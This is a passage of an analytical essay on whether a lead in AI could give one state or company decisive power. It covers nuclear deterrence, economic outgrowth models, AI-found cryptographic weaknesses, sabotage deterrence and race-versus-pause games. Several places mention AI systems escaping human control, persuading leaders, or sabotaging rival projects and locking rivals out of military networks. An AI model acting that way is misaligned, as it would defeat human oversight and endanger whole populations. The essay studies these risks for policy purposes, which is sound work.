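Fearon doubts whether we can usefully define superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to conceive of, as viruses were before modern medicine. They suggest that people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them.

The comparison is a good reason not to be certain that any particular defence will hold. But it gives no probability that a superintelligence would find a way through, and Fearon's case does not rest only on our lack of imagination. It also rests on the attacker's need for confidence in a plan that it can't fully test. (An attacker could test parts of the plan against its own submarines and missiles, though not against a rival's decoys.)

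Timing is a more serious problem for his argument. A countermeasure works only if the defender sees the need for it and has time to put it in place. If a rival's submarines become detectable within a year and take ten years to replace, the possibility of better submarines doesn't help it much. Cheaper measures, such as decoys or new procedures, might fill the gap, and the attacker also needs time to build its sensors and interceptors, which others may notice. So Fearon is most convincing about a slow takeoff or an advantage that needs a lot of visible hardware, and less convincing about a sudden advantage that its owner can keep secret.

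His argument also depends on the defender's leaders remaining willing to retaliate. Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could control minds on a large scale, but he considers the idea fanciful. Bostrom lists social manipulation as one of the superpowers. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 paper that, according to its title, found that AI systems "out-persuade expert humans". But getting a government to give up its only protection is much harder than winning an argument, and its leaders may have advisers, including AI advisers, whose job is to resist such persuasion.

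### From an idea to a weapon

Even a brilliant weapon design has to be built and put to use. Fearon notes that turning an idea for a better drone swarm into a weapon requires factories, production methods and thousands of small decisions, and that the armed forces must then make thousands more to work it into how they fight. People and departments disagree about these decisions, and many hold information that others lack. He concludes that the greatest military benefit of AI may go to the country that uses it to reform its arms industry, and that such reform depends at least as much on politics as on intelligence.

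The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised a more basic objection in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), his review of Bostrom's book. He denied that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom, like Yudkowsky, had pointed out that humans gained a great deal from a fairly small change in the brain. Davis replied that the much larger increase in brain size and complexity before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggested that a superintelligence might compare to us as a human does to a mouse, or only as an elephant does to a mouse. He added that if one machine is merely ten times as fast as another, the slower one can do the same things in ten times the time.

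In *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, replies that Bostrom never claimed a superintelligence would be omnipotent. Humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees even though human power has limits. Saving time can also be a huge advantage. A scientist who thought a million times faster than a human could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. MIRI grants that this speed would help less if the next discovery required a new particle accelerator, because building it could take longer than the thinking.

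How much AI can speed up a weapons project depends on how the project divides its time. Suppose a new weapon takes ten years: six of thinking and four of building and testing. If AI makes the thinking instantaneous and changes nothing else, the project still takes four years, so it is only 2.5 times as fast. In general, if a share b of the original time cannot be shortened, the greatest possible speed-up is 1/b. The tenfold speed-up in the submarine example is therefore possible only if building and testing take up no more than a tenth of the original time, or if AI speeds them up too.

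Aschenbrenner expects robots to do that. If he is right, the bottleneck is temporary, though the first robots must still be built in ordinary factories. Davis's objection is strongest against the claim that intelligence gives power immediately, and weaker against the claim that it gives power after several years of building. The objection is weakest when the result is itself knowledge, because then there is little or nothing to build.

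### What security officials expect

Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior figures in American national security, none of whom felt able to predict how AI would change the field. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who directed the Pentagon's AI centre, said that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared the armed forces to someone with a feast on the table and a jaw wired shut. He thought AI's effect on them would depend mainly on how well they absorbed it.

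The paper also discusses how long states will be able to keep their secrets. Some secrets concern people, such as what ministers said about a war plan. Others concern the physical world or mathematics, and anyone clever enough can rediscover them. The British agency GCHQ invented public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years before outside researchers rediscovered and published it. An AI could make such a discovery without stealing a document or recruiting a spy, and a rival might see only an ordinary data centre.

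### The cryptographic discoveries of 2026

Within months there was a real example. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how the company's researchers had used an AI model to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

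Later discoveries were more serious. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public, and they don't affect the US government's new standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers. The companies had promptly informed the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

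Three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), issued a public warning on 2 December about encryption flaws found by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. They saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), but a separate NSA notice called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Anthropic and OpenAI have not said which algorithms are affected and will not publish their methods.

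The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that nobody had broken RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies thought they might plausibly break encryption with enough computing power. It also reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work, and that it is unclear whether every company paused. The NSA has since disputed the reports that it made such a request (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

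Whatever the agency asked for, two companies had used AI to gain knowledge of obvious value to a spy service, and they had it before the public knew it existed. A state that could secretly read its rivals' messages would have a considerable advantage. It would need no new factories, although using the knowledge might take a great deal of computing power.

But the advantage may not last. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third might too, and everyone knew from the announcement that there was something to find. The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser argued that week for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. A rival could also steal them.

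Post-quantum cryptography, which rests on different mathematics, is the kind of countermeasure Fearon would expect. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to it by the first half of 2027. Large governments may take much longer, and new encryption can't protect messages that a rival has already recorded and may decipher later. Nuclear command is probably a harder target. Fearon suggests protecting its communications with both encryption and printed tables of random codes, which a discovery in mathematics would not reveal.

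The best-supported link between a lead in AI and military power is therefore that AI can find strategically important knowledge before rivals do. A leader with a few years and enough factories could plausibly turn that knowledge into conventional superiority over states without nuclear weapons, though this is less certain. The claim that it could disarm every nuclear power, and be confident enough of success to try, is still conjecture. Fearon's countermeasures make successful disarmament look unlikely as long as rivals have warning, but nobody knows how much warning they would get.

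## Could the leader outgrow the rest of the world without fighting?

A country could come to dominate the others without attacking them if its economy grew until it dwarfed all of theirs combined. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in an essay for the research group Forethought, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He tentatively concludes that a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage this way without breaking any international norm.

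But a country can be far richer than another without being able to dominate it. The American economy is already about fifteen times the size of Russia's, and the United States still cannot dictate to Russia. Davidson leaves military questions out of the essay. In a podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, he and the philosopher William MacAskill suggest that a country with an economy twice the size of its rival's might have technology 30 years ahead, enough for military dominance. Such a leader would still face its rivals' nuclear weapons, but it would have far more resources for getting round them.

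### Why a gap could widen by itself

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio between them stays the same. A leader that starts with 60 per cent of world output still has 60 per cent after every economy has doubled ten times.

Davidson expects AI that can do both mental and physical work to change this. At present, an economy can turn extra output into more machines, but it can't quickly turn it into more workers. Once factories can make robots and AI can run them, extra output also adds labour, which raises output further. The growth rate would then keep rising. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

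Suppose, as an illustration, that each economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. The leader starts at 60 and the rest of the world, taken as one economy, at 40. If the leader initially grows at 3 per cent a year, the rest grow at 2 per cent. After 30 years the leader has reached 600 and the rest 100, so the leader's share is about 86 per cent. After 33 years the leader has reached 6,000 and the rest about 118, so the leader's share is about 98 per cent.

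Davidson uses the same formula, Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's starting output and k sets the pace of growth. If the leader starts at 60 and the rest of the world at 40, the difference between the reciprocals of their outputs stays at 1/40 − 1/60 = 1/120. The rest of the world therefore can't get past 120 before the leader's output becomes infinite. No real economy can grow to infinity, so the formula must fail at some point, and much depends on when it does.

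A milder version of the argument works even if output never becomes infinite. At 3 per cent growth, a country whose economy is 50 per cent larger than a rival's is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path, the rival stays 14 years behind. By the time output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large as the rival's.

### How much the leader would need to start with

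The leader in the illustration starts with more than half of world output, but the United States produces about a quarter. If the other countries traded with one another and grew as a single economy of 75 against its 25, they would outgrow it by the same rule. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output before it can pull away from everyone else.

Davidson thinks the United States might reach a majority of world output through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 to 8 per cent between 1500 and 1900, and a similar eightfold increase in the ratio of American output to everyone else's would give the United States 72 per cent. The comparison is loose, since Britain took four centuries. A bloc of the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produces 50.5 per cent of world output by Davidson's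 rounded figures, so it would lose its majority if Australia left.

A head start in building robots could also shift shares of world output. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated how fast an economy could grow if machines did all its work. He used US government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. In his model, robots and computers replace the workers, as much output as possible goes into new capacity, and there are no new inventions. Physical output doubled roughly every year, or in well under two years when he included construction time.

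If production doubles every year, a two-year head start quadruples it. If the United States began with 25 per cent of world production and quadrupled its output while everyone else's stayed the same, it would have 57 per cent of the total. But production would double yearly only once a robot economy existed. Starting from today's factories, Binder expects overall production to take several years to double and electricity generation to take about four, so the first two years of a head start would add much less. He also describes ordinary exponential growth, so the American share would stop rising once the other countries began doubling at the same pace.

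Even a country with most of the world's output depends on others. The supply chain for chips runs through many countries, and none could quickly reproduce all of it. In one of Davidson's examples, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level, so the leader keeps its share and recovers as growth resumes. Assuming equal losses favors the leader, because a leader that lacked one vital machine could suffer more than the country that makes it. Davidson thinks the leader would more plausibly withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

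Members of a bloc might also fear that some of their partners will later leave them behind. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a common ideology, or commitments that AI helps to enforce, could reassure the members. A single country faces less of this risk, since its government can stop half of its economy from breaking away.

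### Copying

Davidson takes diffusion more seriously than any other objection. Followers can copy technologies that the leader had to discover, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for much of the last century. AI has followed this pattern so far. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on training techniques that American companies had developed. Davidson says that a single graph in OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, showing how performance rose with computing, made similar systems much easier to reproduce.

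Copying weakens the growth argument, because a larger economy gets ahead partly by making more discoveries, and others can use those discoveries too. In the illustration, if each economy immediately learned everything the other discovered, they would grow at the same rate, and the shares would stay at 60 and 40 however fast growth became. Partial copying would slow the leader's rise a lot but not stop it. If each economy gained half as much from the other's size as from its own, the leader's share would be about 69 per cent after it grew tenfold and 81 per cent after it grew a hundredfold, compared with 86 and 98 per cent without copying.

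Trade would spread the technology further. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their systems abroad. Davidson imagines a superintelligent AI telling workers in Germany how to build robots with German machines. Those robots would then build more robots in Germany. If several AI companies competed for the business, the German firms might keep most of the gains.

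To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid many profitable sales, making its own citizens poorer for a time and excluding other democracies. Davidson therefore concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. He is unsure whether it would make that effort. A small group might do so if it had seized power and could run the economy with obedient AI. He thinks the most likely case is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

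### Could a small country do it?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had already argued that a leader can pull far ahead in a gradual takeoff, replied that Davidson overestimates how much copying would help the leader's rivals. Engineers need months or years to reverse-engineer a new product and make their own. If the leader's technology were advancing a hundred times as fast as usual, the product would be obsolete before they finished. He also expected spying to become harder once AI systems did the secret work.

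Kokotajlo concluded that even a small country, such as Israel in his example, could outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of years, and perhaps of months, if nobody attacked or blockaded it. A single company might do the same by selling software and other products and spending the income on materials and labour for robot factories. He dropped a version in which the United States had more than ten times Israel's computing power, because he thought the United States would catch up quite fast. The small country's rivals would have to be unable to build a comparable AI for months, which is a strong condition.

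Davidson answered that followers would have AI to help them copy the leader, possibly including the leader's own AI if the leader sold it. Some suppliers would also have strong bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips, so it could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with the second-place AI company. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligence would find a way around ASML, for example by outbidding ASML for its suppliers.

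Much of their disagreement is about how quickly robot factories could reproduce. If capital doubled once a year, as Binder estimates, a six-month lead would make the leader's industry only about 1.4 times as large as it would otherwise have been. If capital doubled every month, the same lead would make it 64 times as large. Binder's estimate is based on existing production methods, so it does not rule out the faster case. Kokotajlo gives a chance of between 5 and 50 per cent that a superintelligence could design and build microscopic machines of enormous industrial power in under three months.

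### How long the acceleration could last

A shortage of natural resources would probably not stop the growth early. Binder points out that mining accounts for only about 1 per cent of output, so even a large rise in its cost would slow the economy only a little. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. A country could replace fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants, but output would then take closer to two years to double. Binder expects regulation to slow the build-out too, but doubts that every government would refuse the profits for long.

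Binder's data make tenfold growth, or just over three doublings, look possible if AI can replace workers. Growing a hundredfold would take nearly seven doublings. By then the 2017 mix of industries would be a poor guide, and the land a country controls might matter more than it does now.

If every economy hit a technological ceiling at ten times its starting size, the leader's share in the illustration would rise to 86 per cent, then fall back to 60 per cent once the rest had also grown tenfold. Davidson accepts that a lead based only on better technology could be temporary in this way. His second argument is that the leader could make its lead permanent by using it to claim unowned resources, above all in space.

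### When a temporary lead becomes permanent

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for RAND, turned these disputes about growth and copying into a model of two economic blocs. The model follows three gaps between leader and follower: how good their AI-based technology is (T), how widely they use AI (D), and how much hardware they have to run it (H). Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means equality and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. After any initial head start has faded, the gaps change at these yearly rates:

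- technology: aT + βD
- deployment: ρT + dD
- hardware: μY + hH

Y is the gap in income, which grows with the other gaps. If the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware can run, the hardware limits deployment. H then replaces D in the first line, because only AI that is running produces experience to learn from. Sytsma tried a wide range of values for each constant.

| Constant | What it measures | Values tried |
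|---|---|---|
| a | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| d | Effect of the deployment gap on its own growth | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| h | Effect of the hardware gap on its own growth | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use of AI improves it | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better AI widens its use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much higher income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | Strength of the hardware bottleneck | 0.1 to 0.9 |
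| η | Productivity of AI relative to a human worker | 1 to 16 |

A negative value of a, d or h means the gap tends to close, for example through copying. At a = −0.14, the technology gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. A positive a means better AI speeds up AI research enough to outweigh copying. With the values in the table, the lead always widens when a is positive.

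A lead can also widen when a is negative. Sytsma describes a "development flywheel" in which use improves the AI and better AI gets more use. If hardware is plentiful, this loop widens the lead faster than copying narrows it when βρ > ad. Suppose the technology and deployment gaps each tend to close at 20 per cent a year, so that ad is 0.04. The lead then grows if β and ρ are both 0.3, because their product is 0.09, but shrinks if both are 0.1, because their product is only 0.01.

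When hardware is scarce, the leader can spend its extra income on more of it, use more AI, learn from that use and earn still more. If investment responds quickly, this loop makes the leader dominant when βμ > a(h + μ). With a and h both at −0.2, a μ of 0.1 is enough if β is above 0.2. A μ of 0.01 would require a β above 3.8, far beyond the range Sytsma considers possible. A μ of 0.1 corresponds to spending about 10 per cent of GDP on AI infrastructure, which Sytsma likens to wartime mobilisation, so this path to dominance requires an extraordinary national effort unless copying is slow.

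Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times over 20 simulated years, with values drawn at random from the ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment adjusted either quickly or slowly. In about 21 per cent of the runs, the gaps closed. In another 28 per cent, they widened slowly, leaving the leader about 30 per cent richer on average at the end. In the other 51 per cent, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower, which requires growing about 26 percentage points faster every year. The share of runs with this outcome ranged from 39 per cent, with a 3-month head start and investment that adjusted slowly, to 62 per cent, with a 24-month head start and investment that adjusted quickly.

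These percentages describe the values Sytsma tried and are not forecasts. Because *a* was equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.30 and 0.50, about five-eighths of the runs, or 2,500, assumed that AI progress feeds on itself. Those runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. Between 5 and 6 per cent of the other 1,500 or so runs produced such a gap, 82 in all, and 80 of these came from reinvestment in hardware. The headline result therefore depends mostly on the range chosen for *a*.

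The top of that range depends on a guess about how much of the leader's gain others would copy. Sytsma supposed that automated research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter for the economy, and that a quarter of the gain would stay with the leader. These assumptions give a value of 0.53, which Sytsma rounded down to 0.5. Studies of past AI progress give some support for the figure of one half, but the share that stays with the leader is an assumption. If that share were a twentieth instead of a quarter, the top value would be about 0.1.

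In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives the median time to a hundredfold gap as about 10 years when AI progress feeds on itself and 14.5 years when it does not. The fastest cases took three years. Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest restrictions on the leader's technology and hardware prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of cases where AI progress did not feed on itself, but in only 12 per cent of cases where it did. Restricting the leader's foreign markets was much less effective in both kinds of case.

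Sytsma agrees with Davidson that growth alone could make a temporary lead permanent, and that the outcome depends on whether the leader's gains build up faster than they spread. But Sytsma's model has no trade in goods or services, so it leaves out the main reason Davidson expects technology to spread. It also has no threshold at half of world output, because it tracks only the ratios between the two blocs. This makes dominance by a small leader look easier than it does in Davidson's essay. Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that copying gets no stronger as the gap grows. If copying did get stronger, the gap would level off at a large but finite size in some of the cases where the model has it growing forever.

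### One company against the world

A company starts with a far smaller share of the world economy than a large country does, so Christiano, in Grace's reading group, said a billion-dollar team would need a 10,000-fold gain in productivity. That would make its billion dollars worth 10 trillion, which he called only a modest fraction of world output. He added that a thousandfold gain would still leave the team smaller than the world's armed forces.

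Davidson works out how a much richer company might outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, and then more physical capital than everybody else combined before a rival caught up. He puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. A company that bought $1 trillion of factories and robots and doubled them every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson at first expected robot factories to take about a year to double when human-level AI arrived. He later decided that the company would have much better AI by the start of the nine months, which made the plan more plausible, though he still considers it unlikely. A company has one advantage over a country because it can refuse a sale that would help its rivals without having to restrain thousands of independent firms.

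Reading group participant diegocaleiro thought the 10,000-fold requirement was too strict. A project might need to surpass only a well-chosen part of the world, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. It could also steal wealth faster than others created it, or settle for narrower control, enough to block certain long-run changes in how society evolves while leaving the rest alone.

Christiano doubted that such a limited power would matter much. He also did not think AI was better suited to theft than to honest production, and he expected governments to seize a dominant firm's assets before it could plunder the world. He took more seriously one exception, in which AI research suddenly became the most valuable resource and a company's share of the world's wealth might jump from 0.01 per cent to 90 per cent. He thought this unlikely, especially if people saw the change coming, because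 the company's price would rise in advance and others would invest in the same research.

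## What would rivals do before one of them got ahead?

A government can act before a rival's lead in AI becomes decisive. If it expects the leader to dominate it later, its best chance of preventing this is while the two are still close. It could race to get ahead, sabotage the leader's project, go to war, or bargain for limits on both sides. The government would be acting on what it believes, so it might do any of these things even if nobody could in fact gain a decisive strategic advantage.

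*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) describes what such beliefs could lead to if no international agreement prevents the development of dangerous AI. It assumes that once AI does most AI research, whoever has the best AI also improves it fastest. The superpowers therefore race, and the race ends in one of three ways: one of them becomes permanently dominant, people lose control of the AI, or a superpower that sees it is losing attacks the leader's AI programme and starts a war. War is most likely when progress is predictable or hard to hide, because the trailing superpower can then see that it is losing while it still has time to attack.

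This forecast depends on the lead continuing to grow. If laggards could copy or buy the leader's AI, as Davidson thinks they often could, they would have much less reason to gamble on a war.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, argues that the threat of sabotage could keep anyone from getting ahead. A state that tries to build superintelligence alone must expect its rivals to wreck the attempt. They might begin with cyberattacks on its data centres and go on to missile strikes on the data centres or their power supply. Each leading state can threaten the others in this way, so none can count on finishing first. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. It argues that MAIM is already the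 default situation and that governments should make it more stable.

Sabotaging a rival's AI project only partly resembles nuclear deterrence. The saboteur must strike first, before the project succeeds, at a country that has not attacked it, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an attack that nobody could miss.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three claims. The first is that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. The second is that China would act on this fear and delay American AI by at least six months. The third is that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Delaney gives these claims probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 per cent, each assuming the earlier ones hold, which makes about 25 per cent for all three.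 Even if all three hold, the standoff might not last for the years that careful development could take.

China would first have to detect the danger. Delaney thinks it probably could, because American projects are unlikely to keep Chinese spies out and a takeoff lasting months or years would leave time to react. But a spy can report what an AI does today more easily than what its successors will make possible. Many influential people in China also doubt that the present kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, and if they are wrong, they may recognize the danger too late.

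China would also have to decide when to act. The United States could keep adding chips and enlarging its training runs, and no single step would seem worth a war. Delaney replies that vague threats can deter too. Russia doesn't know which intrusion would make NATO countries shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew they never would. China could also start with small attacks to show the United States what it wouldn't tolerate, though this would work only if those attacks did enough damage to matter.

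If they did not, China would have to escalate. Delaney lists steps from cyberattacks to cutting cables, assassinating researchers, firing conventional missiles and, finally, exploding nuclear weapons high above the United States to destroy its electronics. The more severe steps would delay AI for longer but are far more likely to start a war. Meanwhile the United States could harden its data centres, spread training over many sites or threaten fierce retaliation.

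Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, which would make a preventive war less likely but also leave them unprepared for an AI that escaped control. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI going through an intelligence explosion. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would add to the danger.

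A government that wanted this kind of deterrence to work would have to leave its own projects exposed. Delaney mentions building data centres in remote places, so that rivals could sabotage them with less loss of life, and forgoing the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what was going on. Such openness would also help thieves, and it is hard to imagine either superpower choosing it.

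### Why the danger might not stop a race

*The Nuclear Fallacy* (2026), an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that deterrence will fail because the prize for finishing first is too large. In 1960 the Soviet Union knew that enough American submarines and missile silos would survive a surprise attack to retaliate, so the "monopolist interval", the time in which one side could act with impunity, was practically zero. With AGI the interval might never end, because an AGI might improve itself, sabotage the rival's project and lock the rival out of its own military networks. Each side would then want to deploy first, even if it knew its AI was unsafe.

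Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models the argument mathematically. In a much simplified version, the first AGI brings ruin with probability q, in which case each side loses D. The side that deploys first gets a prize V and the other gets S, so their expected payoffs are V − qD and S − qD. Because a larger D lowers both payoffs equally, the advantage of being first is V − S however large D is. Tan uses "suicide region" for the cases in which both sides rationally deploy despite an expected loss, and finds that the region widens as D grows.

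Tan suggests making unsafe deployment too expensive by imposing a liability of 2D, the combined damage to both sides. Tan also suggests giving the loser a share of the winnings, which would make second place more bearable. Sharing looks more promising between states because no court could collect 2D from a superpower, though the loser would have to trust the winner's promise.

The cancellation follows from Tan's assumption that holding back makes nobody safer, because the rival will deploy anyway at the same risk. The Lowy article also assumes that the winner could disarm a nuclear power, which is still conjecture.

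### Why a race might defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the same large prize but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that anyone who wants to race because they expect superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage must also accept that racing is extremely dangerous. They do not try to settle whether superintelligence would bring that advantage.

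If superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, a rival would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. The leader could avoid this danger only if the rival did not understand what was at stake, could not see how far the project had got, or thought it could win the race. A rival that does not understand the stakes is not racing, so there is no need to beat it. A project that needs so many chips and so much electricity would be very hard to hide. If the rival thinks it can win, the race must be close, and neither side can spare time for safety. The leader faces a similar dilemma over security, because weak security would let the rival steal its work and erase its advantage, while strong security may lead the rival to attack.

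Katzke and Futerman apply the same reasoning to control. An AI that could defeat every army would be a mortal danger to its own country if people lost control of it. They also think it could gain such an advantage only through extremely rapid progress, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even an obedient AI would enable a few people at home, such as the head of the project or part of the security establishment, to overpower everyone else, so an American victory could destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

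A leader might instead pull ahead gradually, for example by outgrowing its rivals. Katzke and Futerman consider this less likely, because rivals would see it coming and interfere, and because the technology would spread. Their argument is weaker here, since rivals would have to attack a nuclear power merely because its economy was growing quickly, and there would be no obvious time to do it.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the superpowers face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does too. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if neither races and 1 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks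 there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will.

The low figure comes from the paper's assumption that restraint is worth much more than racing. The paper also describes a less comfortable case, in which the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the United States regards Chinese dominance as no better than a loss of control, it will build the AI. Inspections that brought the second figure below 10 per cent would reverse the decision, so much depends on whether the two sides can check each other's compliance.

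### A game of racing and pausing

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) works out when a pause would be in a state's own interest. In its game, two states each choose once whether to race or to pause and put safety first. If people keep control of the AI, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing. If people lose control, both states get −C. The probability of losing control is zero if the winner paused and 15 per cent if it raced, a figure based on surveys of experts.

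Racing makes a state more likely to win, by an amount that depends on σ, which measures how uncertain the contest is. Suppose the states are equally capable, W is 1 and σ is 0.2. If both race or neither does, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.15/0.2)), or about 68 per cent.

Now let C be 1, so that catastrophe is as much worse than a safe defeat as a safe victory is better. A state that races alone can expect 0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15), or about 0.48. One that pauses while its rival races can expect 0.32 − 0.68 × 0.15, or about 0.22. The full set of payoffs to one state is:

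| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It pauses** | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| **It races** | 0.48 | 0.28 |

In the world that Roussel and colleagues call Trust, each state does best to copy the other, as in *The Manhattan Trap*. But in Trust a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 70 per cent likely to pause, because racing alone is almost as good as a joint pause, and pausing alone is clearly worse than a joint race.

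Changing C gives two of the other worlds. If C is below about 0.76, each state races whatever the other does, which is Preemption. If C is above about 2.16, each pauses whatever the other does, which is Safe Harmony. The last world, Subversion, arises only when the rivals are unequal. A clear lead can make the leader more careful and the laggard more reckless. Suppose C is again 1, and one state is far enough ahead to win 73 per cent of the time when both make the same choice. The leader then prefers to pause because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because this raises its chance of winning from 27 to 44 per cent.

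If the loser kept 30 per cent of the value of winning, the smaller prize would make a pause easier, and the two thresholds for equal rivals would fall to about 0.23 and 1.22. With σ at 0.1 and W back at 1, greater certainty would make a pause harder. The thresholds would rise to 1.59 and 8.86, because the extra speed from racing would decide more of the contests.

The harm from a catastrophe cancels out in Tan's model but not in this one, because here restraint reduces the danger. The risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent if both states race, about 10 per cent if one does, and zero if neither does. If one state can lower the risk by pausing alone, the prospect of a large enough catastrophe can deter it from racing. If its rival would deploy an equally dangerous AI anyway, Tan's conclusion is more convincing.

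Roussel and colleagues make pausing look more attractive than a real moratorium might be. In their model, two states that pause still get a safe superintelligence, and each has an even chance of owning it. Under a real moratorium, a government might have to wait indefinitely, with no assurance that anyone would ever solve the safety problem. Each state in the model also chooses only once, so it can't pause for a year and then break the moratorium.

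They think the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and cite the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the safety institutes several governments have set up since. But the value of C that matters is the one the people in charge act on. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration wants "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people intended.

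### Are the superpowers already racing?

Rendall and colleagues warn that a country that joins a race might lose it, provoke a war, or win and then lose control of its AI. War could start through miscalculation, because AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and each side might believe it is stronger. A country might also enter a crisis without knowing that a hidden cyberattack had weakened it. Aschenbrenner argued that an American lead would make AI safer, because the United States could use part of that lead for safety research. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China would not attack first and the United States would actually use the time for safety.

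They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. Neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that American sources, many in the technology industry, have produced almost all the talk of a Chinese race for superintelligence. But they warn that China may start racing if it comes to believe the United States already is.

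The historian Niall Ferguson disagrees. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), he describes two "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. Some evidence supports him. Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. A company's roadmap does not prove that the Chinese state has decided to race, but it may still worry American officials. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* therefore urges governments to set up ways of coordinating now, before they agree on whether superintelligence is near or how much is at stake.

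### Countries that cannot race

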